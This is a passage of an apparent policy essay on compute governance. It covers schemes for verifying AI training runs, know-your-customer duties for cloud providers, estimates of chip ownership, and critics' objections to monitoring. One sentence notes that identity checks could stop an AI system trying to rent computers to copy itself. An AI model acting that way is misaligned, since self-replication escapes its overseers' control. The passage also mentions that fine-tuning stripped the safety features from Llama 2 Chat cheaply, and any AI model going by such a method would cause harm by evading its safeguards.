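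Forgery has been harder to prevent. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed a set of tests that together cover every attack then known from the Proof-of-Learning literature. Inspectors would look for odd jumps in the model's error over time and in how much its weights change, then retrain the suspicious segments. Retraining takes so much compute that they could do it for only a few segments. The tests also assume that the inspector sees the entire transcript. Shavit's definition requires a guarantee against new attacks, which tests for the known ones don't provide.

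*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a customer pays a provider to adjust a model and wants to know whether the provider followed instructions. The provider seals a record of every step before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. This auditor also sees the data and the weights. In separate tests on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, the team reproduced 2,100 steps exactly. By the paper's figures, an auditor who repeats 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of catching a single altered step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten were altered. Directing the checks toward unusual steps cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It took 38% longer than random checks when the provider had skipped updates, because the skipped steps did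 not look unusual.

Cryptography might remove the need for that. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Shavit dismissed such proofs in 2023 as too inefficient for long sequences of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this problem by proving something about the finished model rather than how the developer trained it. For a model of 13 billion weights, a proof takes 131 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. Such a proof could support a rule about which capabilities a model is allowed to have, but an inspector couldn't use it to find out how much computation or what data went into the model.

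Other work has tried to replace the logging firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a scheme close to Shavit's, in which chips sign measurements of their own activity with a secret key. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) would leave the chips unchanged and place a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world to compute hashes of all the traffic. An inspector could later demand the data behind any hash and have a trusted facility check whether the declared work would have produced that data. If the owner misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would expose this with 96% probability, however much traffic there was.

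This design would suit older chips that lack the security features Shavit's proposal requires, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. It should make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building over the cables, but it would not prevent the training itself, and someone would still have to watch the building for hidden transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

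Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the whole field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), drawing on 18 expert interviews. Like Shavit, they consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. They think states could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification. Three are technical (security features on chips, taps on the cables between them and sensors for things like power use), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They expect that states could probably circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. One problem they list as unsolved is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun of training. This is essentially Shavit's problem, still open two years later, and none of the 2026 papers claims to have solved it for an owner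 who controls the whole run.

Treaty drafters seem to prefer the simpler parts of Shavit's scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three would have inspectors rerun declared work, the part of the scheme that depends on authentic transcripts.

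### What the scheme would miss

Shavit acknowledges that by 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-center chips, many without the security features he requires. He also warns that governments might be unable to add those features later, or even to find the chips. He expects old chips to matter less as new ones get faster. But Scher and colleagues' argument about absolute numbers applies here, because a hidden cluster does not become less capable when the rest of the world buys better chips.

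The size of the gap depends on how large a cluster can stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to find, even if nobody is trying to conceal them, and Scher and colleagues expect much the same. Ten thousand H100s running at half their full speed could complete the 10^25 FLOP run in Shavit's example in about 23 days. Shavit's inspectors would never sample those chips, because the chips would not be in the directory.

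A more awkward gap is that owners must declare some chips but do not have to open them to monitoring. Data-center chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell this work from training. He would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small research projects, because compliance would be prohibitively expensive for them. Until someone solved this problem, the system could verify the use of only those chips that owners agreed to have monitored, and an owner could hide training on the rest. He hopes that governments could press owners to include more chips over time.

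Several groups have tried to recognize training from the outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from their classifier's training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses only readings that NVIDIA chips already provide.

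An owner would have some ways to deceive such a classifier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests three decision rules on loads whose type was known. All five loads that were not training registered as training. One was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Another was a decoy that performs the steps of training and discards the result, which should also fool Gargiulo and Kulp's method. False alarms like these would waste inspectors' time and give owners an excuse when a real alarm came. For the problem of exempted chips, missing real training is the more serious error. Two of the three rules recognized asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for one another, only about half the time.

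Shavit's alternative is to restrict the connections between exempted chips so that nobody can combine them for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds such limits promising for chips that only run finished models and harder to cheat than other simple measurements, but says they have many drawbacks. It also warns that better distributed training methods may make it difficult to exempt even data centers with a few hundred chips.

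Monitoring only data-center chips would exempt home computers, but not small projects that run on data-center hardware. An inspector cannot tell from one slice of weights whether it belongs to a huge model or a small one, so Shavit requires a transcript for every run, large or small, that appears on a sampled chip. A university group that trained a modest model on eight H100s would have to keep the same kinds of records as a frontier laboratory, unless someone found another way to prove that its run was short.

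Shavit acknowledges that small models outside his scheme can be harmful, and gives the example of image-recognition models for terrorists' drones. Training a given model also takes less compute over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. Five or six of the fast chips in Shavit's example could then train it in a month. By his formula, inspectors would have to check nearly half of his 10 million chips every month to catch that run. Shavit replies that society most needs time to adapt to new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest runs, and that those runs should stay easy to detect. His argument is reasonable if a few years' warning is enough to prepare for an ability before small runs can produce it, but someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger would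 not accept it.

The owner of an illegal run could send the model to people with consumer GPUs in the 30 days after the run ends, before anyone checks a chip. Shavit says inspectors could catch a run before it is complete by lowering their threshold to a fraction of H and sampling continuously. The number of inspections would rise in proportion, so catching runs at a tenth of their final size would take about 2,300 inspectors instead of 232.

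## Watching large users through cloud companies

Shavit's scheme needs inspectors because only the owner of a chip knows what it has been computing. When the owner rents the chip out, the bill already records part of this, namely who used the chip and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest users of AI chips, keep records on them and report any that look risky.

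Banks have long had "know-your-customer" (KYC) duties of this kind. Microsoft called for an AI version in May 2023, although it would be one of the companies doing the checking.

### Why rentals are easier to control than sales

In 2023, US export controls still let Chinese companies rent advanced AI chips through the cloud, and US providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. A bill before Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would take business from US cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere, so they preferred supervised rentals.

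They also consider sales controls blunt. Once a chip has left the country, the US cannot take it back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A rented chip provides computing power only while the rental lasts. The provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut them off at any time. A government could therefore leave small rentals alone, restrict large ones, and change the limit later without recalling any hardware.

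This advantage is greatest during a training run, because a customer who has already finished a model and downloaded the weights still has the model after being cut off.

### What the provider would have to do

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total FLOP, at first near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) and convert them to FLOP. It would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

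They expect few surprises, because anyone who needs thousands of GPUs usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. They also expect most customers to be far below the threshold and a few far above it.

The checks would resemble those for opening a company bank account. A customer would show proof of incorporation and list its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also give the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of key staff and "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check this against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer was renting it out to others. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that the checks could also stop an AI system that tried to rent computers to copy itself, since such a system would not be a legitimate legal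 entity.

Providers would have to report high-risk customers, such as organizations on US sanctions or trade-restriction lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose funding is unclear. A customer would also count as high-risk if it requested far more compute than the leading models need, so the government might hear about an unusually ambitious project before it began, even if the developer was respectable. Providers would keep records of the large rentals they granted or refused. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a customer.

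The provider could do all this without looking at the customer's code or data, because the order and the bill show the type of chip, the hours and how the chips are networked. But it could not easily confirm a customer's stated purpose. Egan and Heim acknowledge this, and note that some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed so that even the provider cannot see the customer's data.

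### From chip-hours to FLOP

A chip-hour is 3,600 seconds of work. At about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and with training achieving 40% of that speed, one H100-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25,

2 × 10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 14 million H100-hours

To use that many hours, a customer would have to rent about 6,400 H100s for 90 days or 1,600 for a year. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the bill would be $28 million. A university group with eight H100s would take almost 200 years to reach the threshold. A start-up that ran 500 of them for a year would reach about a third of the threshold, which is below the 50% warning.

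Data on large models also suggests that few customers would be covered. Egan and Heim expected the initial threshold to capture only a handful of models. Epoch's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen of them are estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more, and only eight developers made those sixteen.

A higher threshold would cover even fewer customers. The 2023 executive order used 10^26 FLOP. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) calculate that a customer running H100s at 34% of full speed would need about 60,000 of them for 90 days to reach it. Their figure looks too high, since 38,000 chips would be enough if each had a full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, but only a few companies could obtain even that many.

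Chip-hours alone do not show how fast the customer's software ran. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 is rated at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. To avoid missing anyone, a provider would have to assume this speed and perfect efficiency, which would lower the threshold to 2.8 million H100-hours, or 320 chips running for a year, and extend the scheme to customers a fifth of the size.

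Counting hours can also make a customer look more dangerous than it is. Egan and Heim say that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A company that used 1,600 H100s for a year solely to answer users' questions would cross the threshold without training anything. Whether a customer crosses it also depends on the period over which the provider adds up the hours, which Egan and Heim do not specify.

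Whether the scheme continues to cover few customers depends on how the government adjusts the threshold. Egan and Heim would lower it as training became more efficient and raise it if society got better at handling the risks. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 500,000 H100-hours after three years to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4. Anyone who rented 59 H100s for a year, at a cost of about $1 million, would then have to go through the checks. If the threshold instead rose with the compute used to train the largest models, the number of customers would stay small, but the scheme would soon stop covering models like GPT-4.

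### Lessons from the banks

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has some interest in a high figure. The government spends much less, with only $229 million in the 2024 US budget for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the Treasury that enforces the rules.

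A scheme for compute should cost far less. Only a few providers could supply enough chips, each would have few customers above the threshold, and those customers would already have most of the required documents because their banks ask for them too. This argument is convincing while the threshold is near the frontier, but weaker if the threshold falls to a million-dollar rental.

US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore want penalties large enough to deter violations and suggest rewarding employees who report them. They warn that enforcement could be difficult because cloud companies know much more about the technology than the regulator would.

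Because banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began to divide larger sums among several days or accounts. This is called structuring, and US law now makes it a crime. A developer could similarly divide a project among accounts or cloud companies so that each part stayed below the threshold. This would usually be less practical than dividing a bank transaction, because chips in separate data centers exchange results slowly.

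A provider can check whether several of its accounts belong to the same customer. Finding a customer that uses several providers would require competing companies to share information, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what the law allows. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A developer that moved from one provider to the next might never reach the limit at any of them, but it would still need an unusually large cluster each time.

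Customers could also move to countries without such rules. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes common standards and names countries with weak safeguards. Egan and Heim propose an equivalent for compute. They think the US could start alone because its companies own most of the world's large data centers, but they expect customers to gradually move to other countries if the US never persuades its partners to join.

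### Companies that own their chips

A company that trains models on its own chips has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim define "compute provider" broadly enough that it could cover in-house use, and suggest that large technology companies could monitor themselves and keep the same records. They thought this would probably need new authority from the president, because the existing order on cloud customers covered only companies that rent out infrastructure. Heim and colleagues say more firmly that a company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use internal.

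This closes the legal gap but loses much of the scheme's appeal. Heim and colleagues want to involve cloud companies partly because AI developers may report unreliably on themselves. If Google had to report on its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, the government would again depend on a developer's own account. The rule would still create records that investigators could demand later, and employees could expose false ones, but no outside company would check them.

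How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and all five companies except Meta rent some of their chips to others. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The two main data centers of Elon Musk's xAI account for roughly another 3%. That leaves at most about a fifth for everyone else, including CoreWeave and other smaller cloud firms that specialize in GPUs.

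The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large US developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (here based on 8-bit speed):

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
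| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, account for about 48% of the five developers' total, though combining the extremes of the estimated ranges gives anything from 30% to 64%. An outside company can therefore probably see around half of the compute these developers use. The other half belongs mostly to the developers' parent companies.

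A government can find OpenAI without an identity check, so for a developer that large the benefit would be an independent figure for its use of compute. At the conversion rate used above, OpenAI's chips could pass the GPT-4 threshold about every eight hours. In 90 days they could perform 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 54 times the threshold in the 2023 order. But a government could learn little from the total about what OpenAI was doing, because the bill would look much the same whether the company had trained one very large model, trained many smaller ones or served its users. Epoch reports that research and serving users each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

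To tell these apart, the provider would have to examine how the chips were working. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible for large jobs. In six interviews, cloud companies told them that providers often collect data on how busy chips are and how machines communicate, to improve their service. In 2024, the largest training runs would have shown up as tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with little traffic to the internet. On one research dataset, software identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm brings in a regulator. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down.

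The identity checks would be more useful for large customers the government does not already know. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems inside Google and Meta, but some goes to smaller developers that rent it. A front company training a large model for somebody else would most likely be among these customers, and the provider may be the only company able to notice it.

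Rental arrangements have also become more complicated since 2023. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a rule would have to specify which company checks the final user. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal makes xAI a compute provider as well as an AI developer, so Egan and Heim's scheme would require it to keep records on a direct competitor.

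That deal means the scheme would cover more of the leading developers' compute, but other plans could reduce its coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. If it runs them in its own data centers, no cloud company will be able to report how much it uses them. The government would then have to rely on Anthropic's own reports, or go back to a chip registry and inspectors like those Shavit proposed.

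## The case against monitoring compute, even at large scale

The inspectors in Shavit's proposal and the cloud companies in Egan and Heim's would give a government a good idea of who could build the most powerful AI systems. Muehlhauser's proposed licenses would also let it decide who may build them. Some critics think nobody should have that much control, even if the rules exempt home computers. Others expect falling costs to make the rules ineffective within a few years, or doubt that computing power is a good indicator of how dangerous a system is.

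### Power over the most capable models

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (May 2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai used a similar idea to argue against regulating AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models and possibly licenses for their developers. Shavit co-wrote the white paper, and Howard thanks him for helping to strengthen the critique.

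Howard argues that a model such as GPT-4 is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that no developer can guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company can still study the weights, retrain the model, use it without restrictions and build its successor faster than any outsider could. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, this access will be an enormous advantage. Howard predicts that ambitious people will look for jobs at the licensed companies or on the licensing board, that others will steal the weights, and that such an imbalance of power will end in domination or violence.

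He also says that control is pointless because anyone who gets hold of the weights can copy them. His fears of a monopoly and a leak could both come true, with law-abiding companies and researchers losing access while criminals and spies still get it. But the more widely the weights leaked, the less the monopoly would be worth, so the two fears can't both come true in full.

This argument is hard to dismiss from the white paper's position, because it starts from the same assumption that AI may become extremely powerful. It is weaker as an objection to monitoring, since a chip registry or a report on a training run does not determine who may have the weights. Shavit writes that many models should be legal to train and open to everyone, and a government could use his system to enforce a rule as mild as a requirement to report large runs. Howard's argument applies to licenses and to limits on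 publishing weights. An opponent of monitoring could reply that a government with inspectors and a list of chips would find those stricter rules much easier to adopt.

Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and licensing did not cause that concentration. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats it as the main problem and questions whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power", with its links to Microsoft, is good for society. Someone who shares that concern might want governments to know more about what large companies do with their chips. A license is riskier, because a newcomer would need permission to compete, and the established companies would try to influence whoever grants it. Howard points out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. Sastry and colleagues' paper had nineteen authors, and five of them, including Sastry, worked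 at OpenAI. Their arguments may still be right, but a company in OpenAI's position could profit from a badly designed license.

Sastry and colleagues accept much of the objection. They cite Howard and warn that powerful actors, including companies, may try to use the state for their own ends. They add that centralized power has historically entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions. They also list technical dangers. If a government can switch chips off remotely, an attacker may learn to do the same, and a central record of everyone's computing would attract spies.

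### Privacy for individuals

Shavit has a separate, ethical objection to policing home computers, but he offers no argument for it. Sastry and colleagues come closer to offering one. People now use computers for their work, friendships, politics and health care, so a record of what someone's computer has done could reveal almost anything about them. To catch forbidden training on gaming cards, a government would have to watch a huge number of people who were only playing games.

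This is a strong argument against monitoring how people use their GPUs, but a sales register doesn't require that. Many countries register cars without tracking their drivers. A GPU register would become intrusive if officials visited owners or required monitoring software. Without those steps, it would avoid Shavit's objection but still be of little use.

Exempting home computers protects their owners' privacy but doesn't address Howard's worry about power. A person with an unmonitored gaming GPU still can't build a frontier model or examine one that a company keeps secret. Shavit's narrow scheme would keep an authoritarian government away from hobbyists, but most people use AI through the services of large companies. Howard warns that whoever controls a powerful model that people get their information from can shape their beliefs and censor what they see. A government that chose which companies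 could train such models would share in that control.

The exemption might even make the concentration worse. A rule that affected every owner of a graphics card would give millions of voters a reason to watch how the government used it. If the rule affects only a few dozen companies, they will watch it most closely, and they can afford lobbyists. This is speculation about politics, but it is a reason not to assume that the narrow scope answers both worries.

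Howard quotes Shavit's sentence about personal computers but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a government would have to police personal computers for the controls to work, because people can connect them over the internet and train a large model together. He claims that gaming hardware held more computing capacity than AI hardware in 2023, and cites Folding@Home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. He writes that only the bombing of data centers and "global surveillance of all computers" would provide the kind of safety the white paper promises. Howard thus largely agrees with Yudkowsky about what a reliable ban would require, but sees those requirements as a reason to oppose a ban.

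Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that massively decentralized training was technically infeasible. Even if Howard was right about the hardware, governments could decide that preventing some violations does not justify monitoring homes.

### Falling costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing AI training could work for a few years at most. They write that people with bad intentions won't apply for a license, so governments would have to look for unlicensed training in data centers. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to search more places in more countries, which would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures".

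Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples of falling training costs. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took only 384 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 60 days. They put the cost below $1 million, although the hourly prices they quote imply $0.8 million to $2.3 million before bulk discounts.

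Falcon is a poor example of a frontier model becoming cheap to train, because its training run took only roughly 1% of the compute used for GPT-4. That estimate assumes the A100 chips achieved 40% of their top speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts the run at about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. No compute threshold set near the frontier would have covered it.

Sastry and colleagues agree that a given ability costs less to develop every year. Like Shavit, they expect new abilities to appear first in the largest runs, as long as larger runs produce better models, and to spread later, so monitoring would mainly affect when people get them. In the meantime, they want society to use the large, governable computers to build defenses against whatever people later do with small ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" is therefore close to the amount of time that supporters of monitoring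 hope to gain.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since come to think the delay would be shorter. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that models anyone can download or rent trail the frontier by a few months at most. To lengthen that delay, a government would have to restrict the publication of weights, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. Without a stated limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow with each advance in AI.

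A supporter of monitoring could answer that the gap is only months because companies are free to publish their weights. A developer starting from scratch would still need many chips, and a chip registry would make those harder to obtain in secret. This may be true, but it means the government would have to control publication as well as chips, which is the escalation the essay predicts.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They had already proposed it as the overall approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would pay experts to find security flaws, help hospitals and power grids test their systems with AI, and screen orders for synthetic biology. These measures would help wherever an attack came from. Keeping powerful models scarce depends on one chokepoint, and a breakthrough that made training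 much cheaper could suddenly remove it before anyone had prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided policymaking that resilience requires.

A government can do both, and the critics are less hostile to hardware controls than their conclusions suggest. They call US export controls on chips "a modest intervention". They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A chip registry passed by Congress after debate would meet the first condition and, to a small degree, the second. An emergency order banning a company from publishing a model would meet all three.

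### Compute as a measure of danger

A government that knew exactly how much compute everyone used might still learn little about risk. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes this argument about thresholds for training runs in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26, but Hooker finds no justification for either number in the policies. She thinks researchers can't predict which abilities appear at which scale well enough for anyone to choose the right threshold.

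Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones, which she attributes to better data and training methods. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many weights. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of weights. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon's training took about five times as much compute, not 22 times. Still, the better model took less compute to train, which is awkward for anyone who treats compute as a measure of ability.

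Developers can also improve a model after training. Hooker notes that extra computation during use, such as when a model reasons at length before it answers, can change the risk without adding to the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, or fine-tune a finished model by training it further, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used fine-tuning to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200 on one GPU. They also mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. They concede that other policies will have to deal with dangerous models of that size.

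Supporters of thresholds reply that they never meant compute to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute one tool among many and want models' capabilities tested as well. On this view, a threshold is a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this filter works because the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, even though some large models perform poorly.

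The filter can also be applied earlier than a test of performance. Hooker would replace compute as the sole criterion with an index that combines several measures of performance, but a regulator can't measure those until the model exists. A regulator can see a large order of chips months before training starts. Hooker's index would probably be a better basis for deciding what a company may do with a finished model, but it would not help find a secret project.

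Hardware monitoring also covers some of what a training threshold misses. Egan and Heim's count of rented chip-hours, for instance, includes running models as well as training them, though it would miss people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Hooker's argument therefore counts against rules that treat every model above a compute threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe, but much less against a duty to report. Dean Ball, another critic, would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models, but says in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that governments could keep reporting requirements for the largest runs. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he calls the 2023 executive order "a plausible first draft" if the aim was to make a few leading companies talk to the government.

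### Sastry and colleagues' guardrails

After listing the dangers of compute governance, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. The first is to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips. They estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also say that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million, but the calculation in their footnote is for GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On their assumptions, the larger run would cost about $520 million. Almost no individual or university could afford either sum.

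Another guardrail is to collect as little information as possible. AI companies keep the size of their training runs secret, and cloud companies say little about where their data centers are. If a regulator leaked those facts, rivals and foreign governments could learn what it takes to copy a model. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would show the regulator only whether a computation had complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. Nuclear inspectors have comparable "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Verification researchers have not yet solved the problems involved in doing this for AI training.

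The proposal would also reserve controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. This answers Howard, who wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, mainly through liability, and to leave development alone. Liability works when the person responsible can pay for the damage. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so a government that believes one is likely has to prevent it. Howard replies that trying to prevent one may itself cause a catastrophe by concentrating power. Neither side can show which danger is larger, and they probably disagree more about this than about chips.

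Regulators would have to review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Sastry and colleagues point to the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins as a possible model. The law behind that program requires a review of its list every two years. They stress that controls can become too strict as well as too loose.

Finally, they want legal safeguards, preferably in statute, that limit which controls a regulator could impose, what information it could demand and from whom. Public consultation, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and judicial review would help to enforce those limits. Courts might do more to ensure that developers get a fair hearing than to narrow a scheme that was too broad. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the licensing of AI models in the US and concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection to algorithms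 or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The government would have to follow proper procedure and define when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model.

These guardrails would protect individuals, safeguard trade secrets and restrain the regulator, but none would reduce the power of the companies that own the chips. Elsewhere in the paper, Sastry and colleagues discuss redistributing AI development within and between countries. Redistribution could help smaller developers, but it would also give governments more say over who gets computing power.

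### Scope creep

A yearly review that can raise or lower a threshold may worry the people it is supposed to reassure, because someone below the threshold this year has no guarantee of staying below it next year. The scheme can also cover more models without any change to the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The 165 would be five times the number on Epoch AI's list in about mid-2025.

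Ball describes a choice similar to the one posed by Egan and Heim's cloud threshold. If governments raise the threshold along with the frontier, smaller companies soon reach the same abilities without being monitored. If they keep it fixed, they must eventually oversee much of the industry. Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. This would keep the share of models covered constant and take the decision away from officials, but it has Ball's first problem, because a model would no longer be covered once others overtook it, however dangerous it was.

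A law could give some reassurance by making the threshold harder to lower than to raise. For example, the regulator might be able to raise it alone but need a vote of the legislature to lower it. MIRI's draft treaty instead makes the limit easier to lower than to raise, and its emergency power to lower it is hard to reconcile with a promise of restraint.

Owners of gaming cards have less to fear from a falling threshold than universities and start-ups. A government can lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 by amending one line, and the new rule would reach organizations that already use data-center chips and deal with companies that keep records. To include gaming cards, the government would have to find millions of owners who have never dealt with the regulator. An explicit statutory exemption for consumer hardware would also create a legal obstacle.

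That exemption would be harder to defend if gaming cards became good enough for dangerous training. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude consumer hardware only "as far as possible", and warn that it may become harder to separate from the hardware that matters, in which case governments "may need to rely more on tools beyond compute governance". They would apparently rather leave a gap in the monitoring than extend it to people's homes, but a frightened government might extend it.

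## Does frontier training need data-center chips?

A promise to leave gaming cards alone is easier to keep if those cards are useless for dangerous training. In 2023, advocates of narrow monitoring believed they were, and Shavit gave the fullest explanation. He wrote that nearly all large training runs used high-end data-center accelerators, mainly because those chips exchange data much faster (900 gigabytes per second for an H100, compared with 64 for an RTX 4090). He added that they generally use less energy for the same work, and that license terms often prevent organizations from putting consumer cards in data centers.

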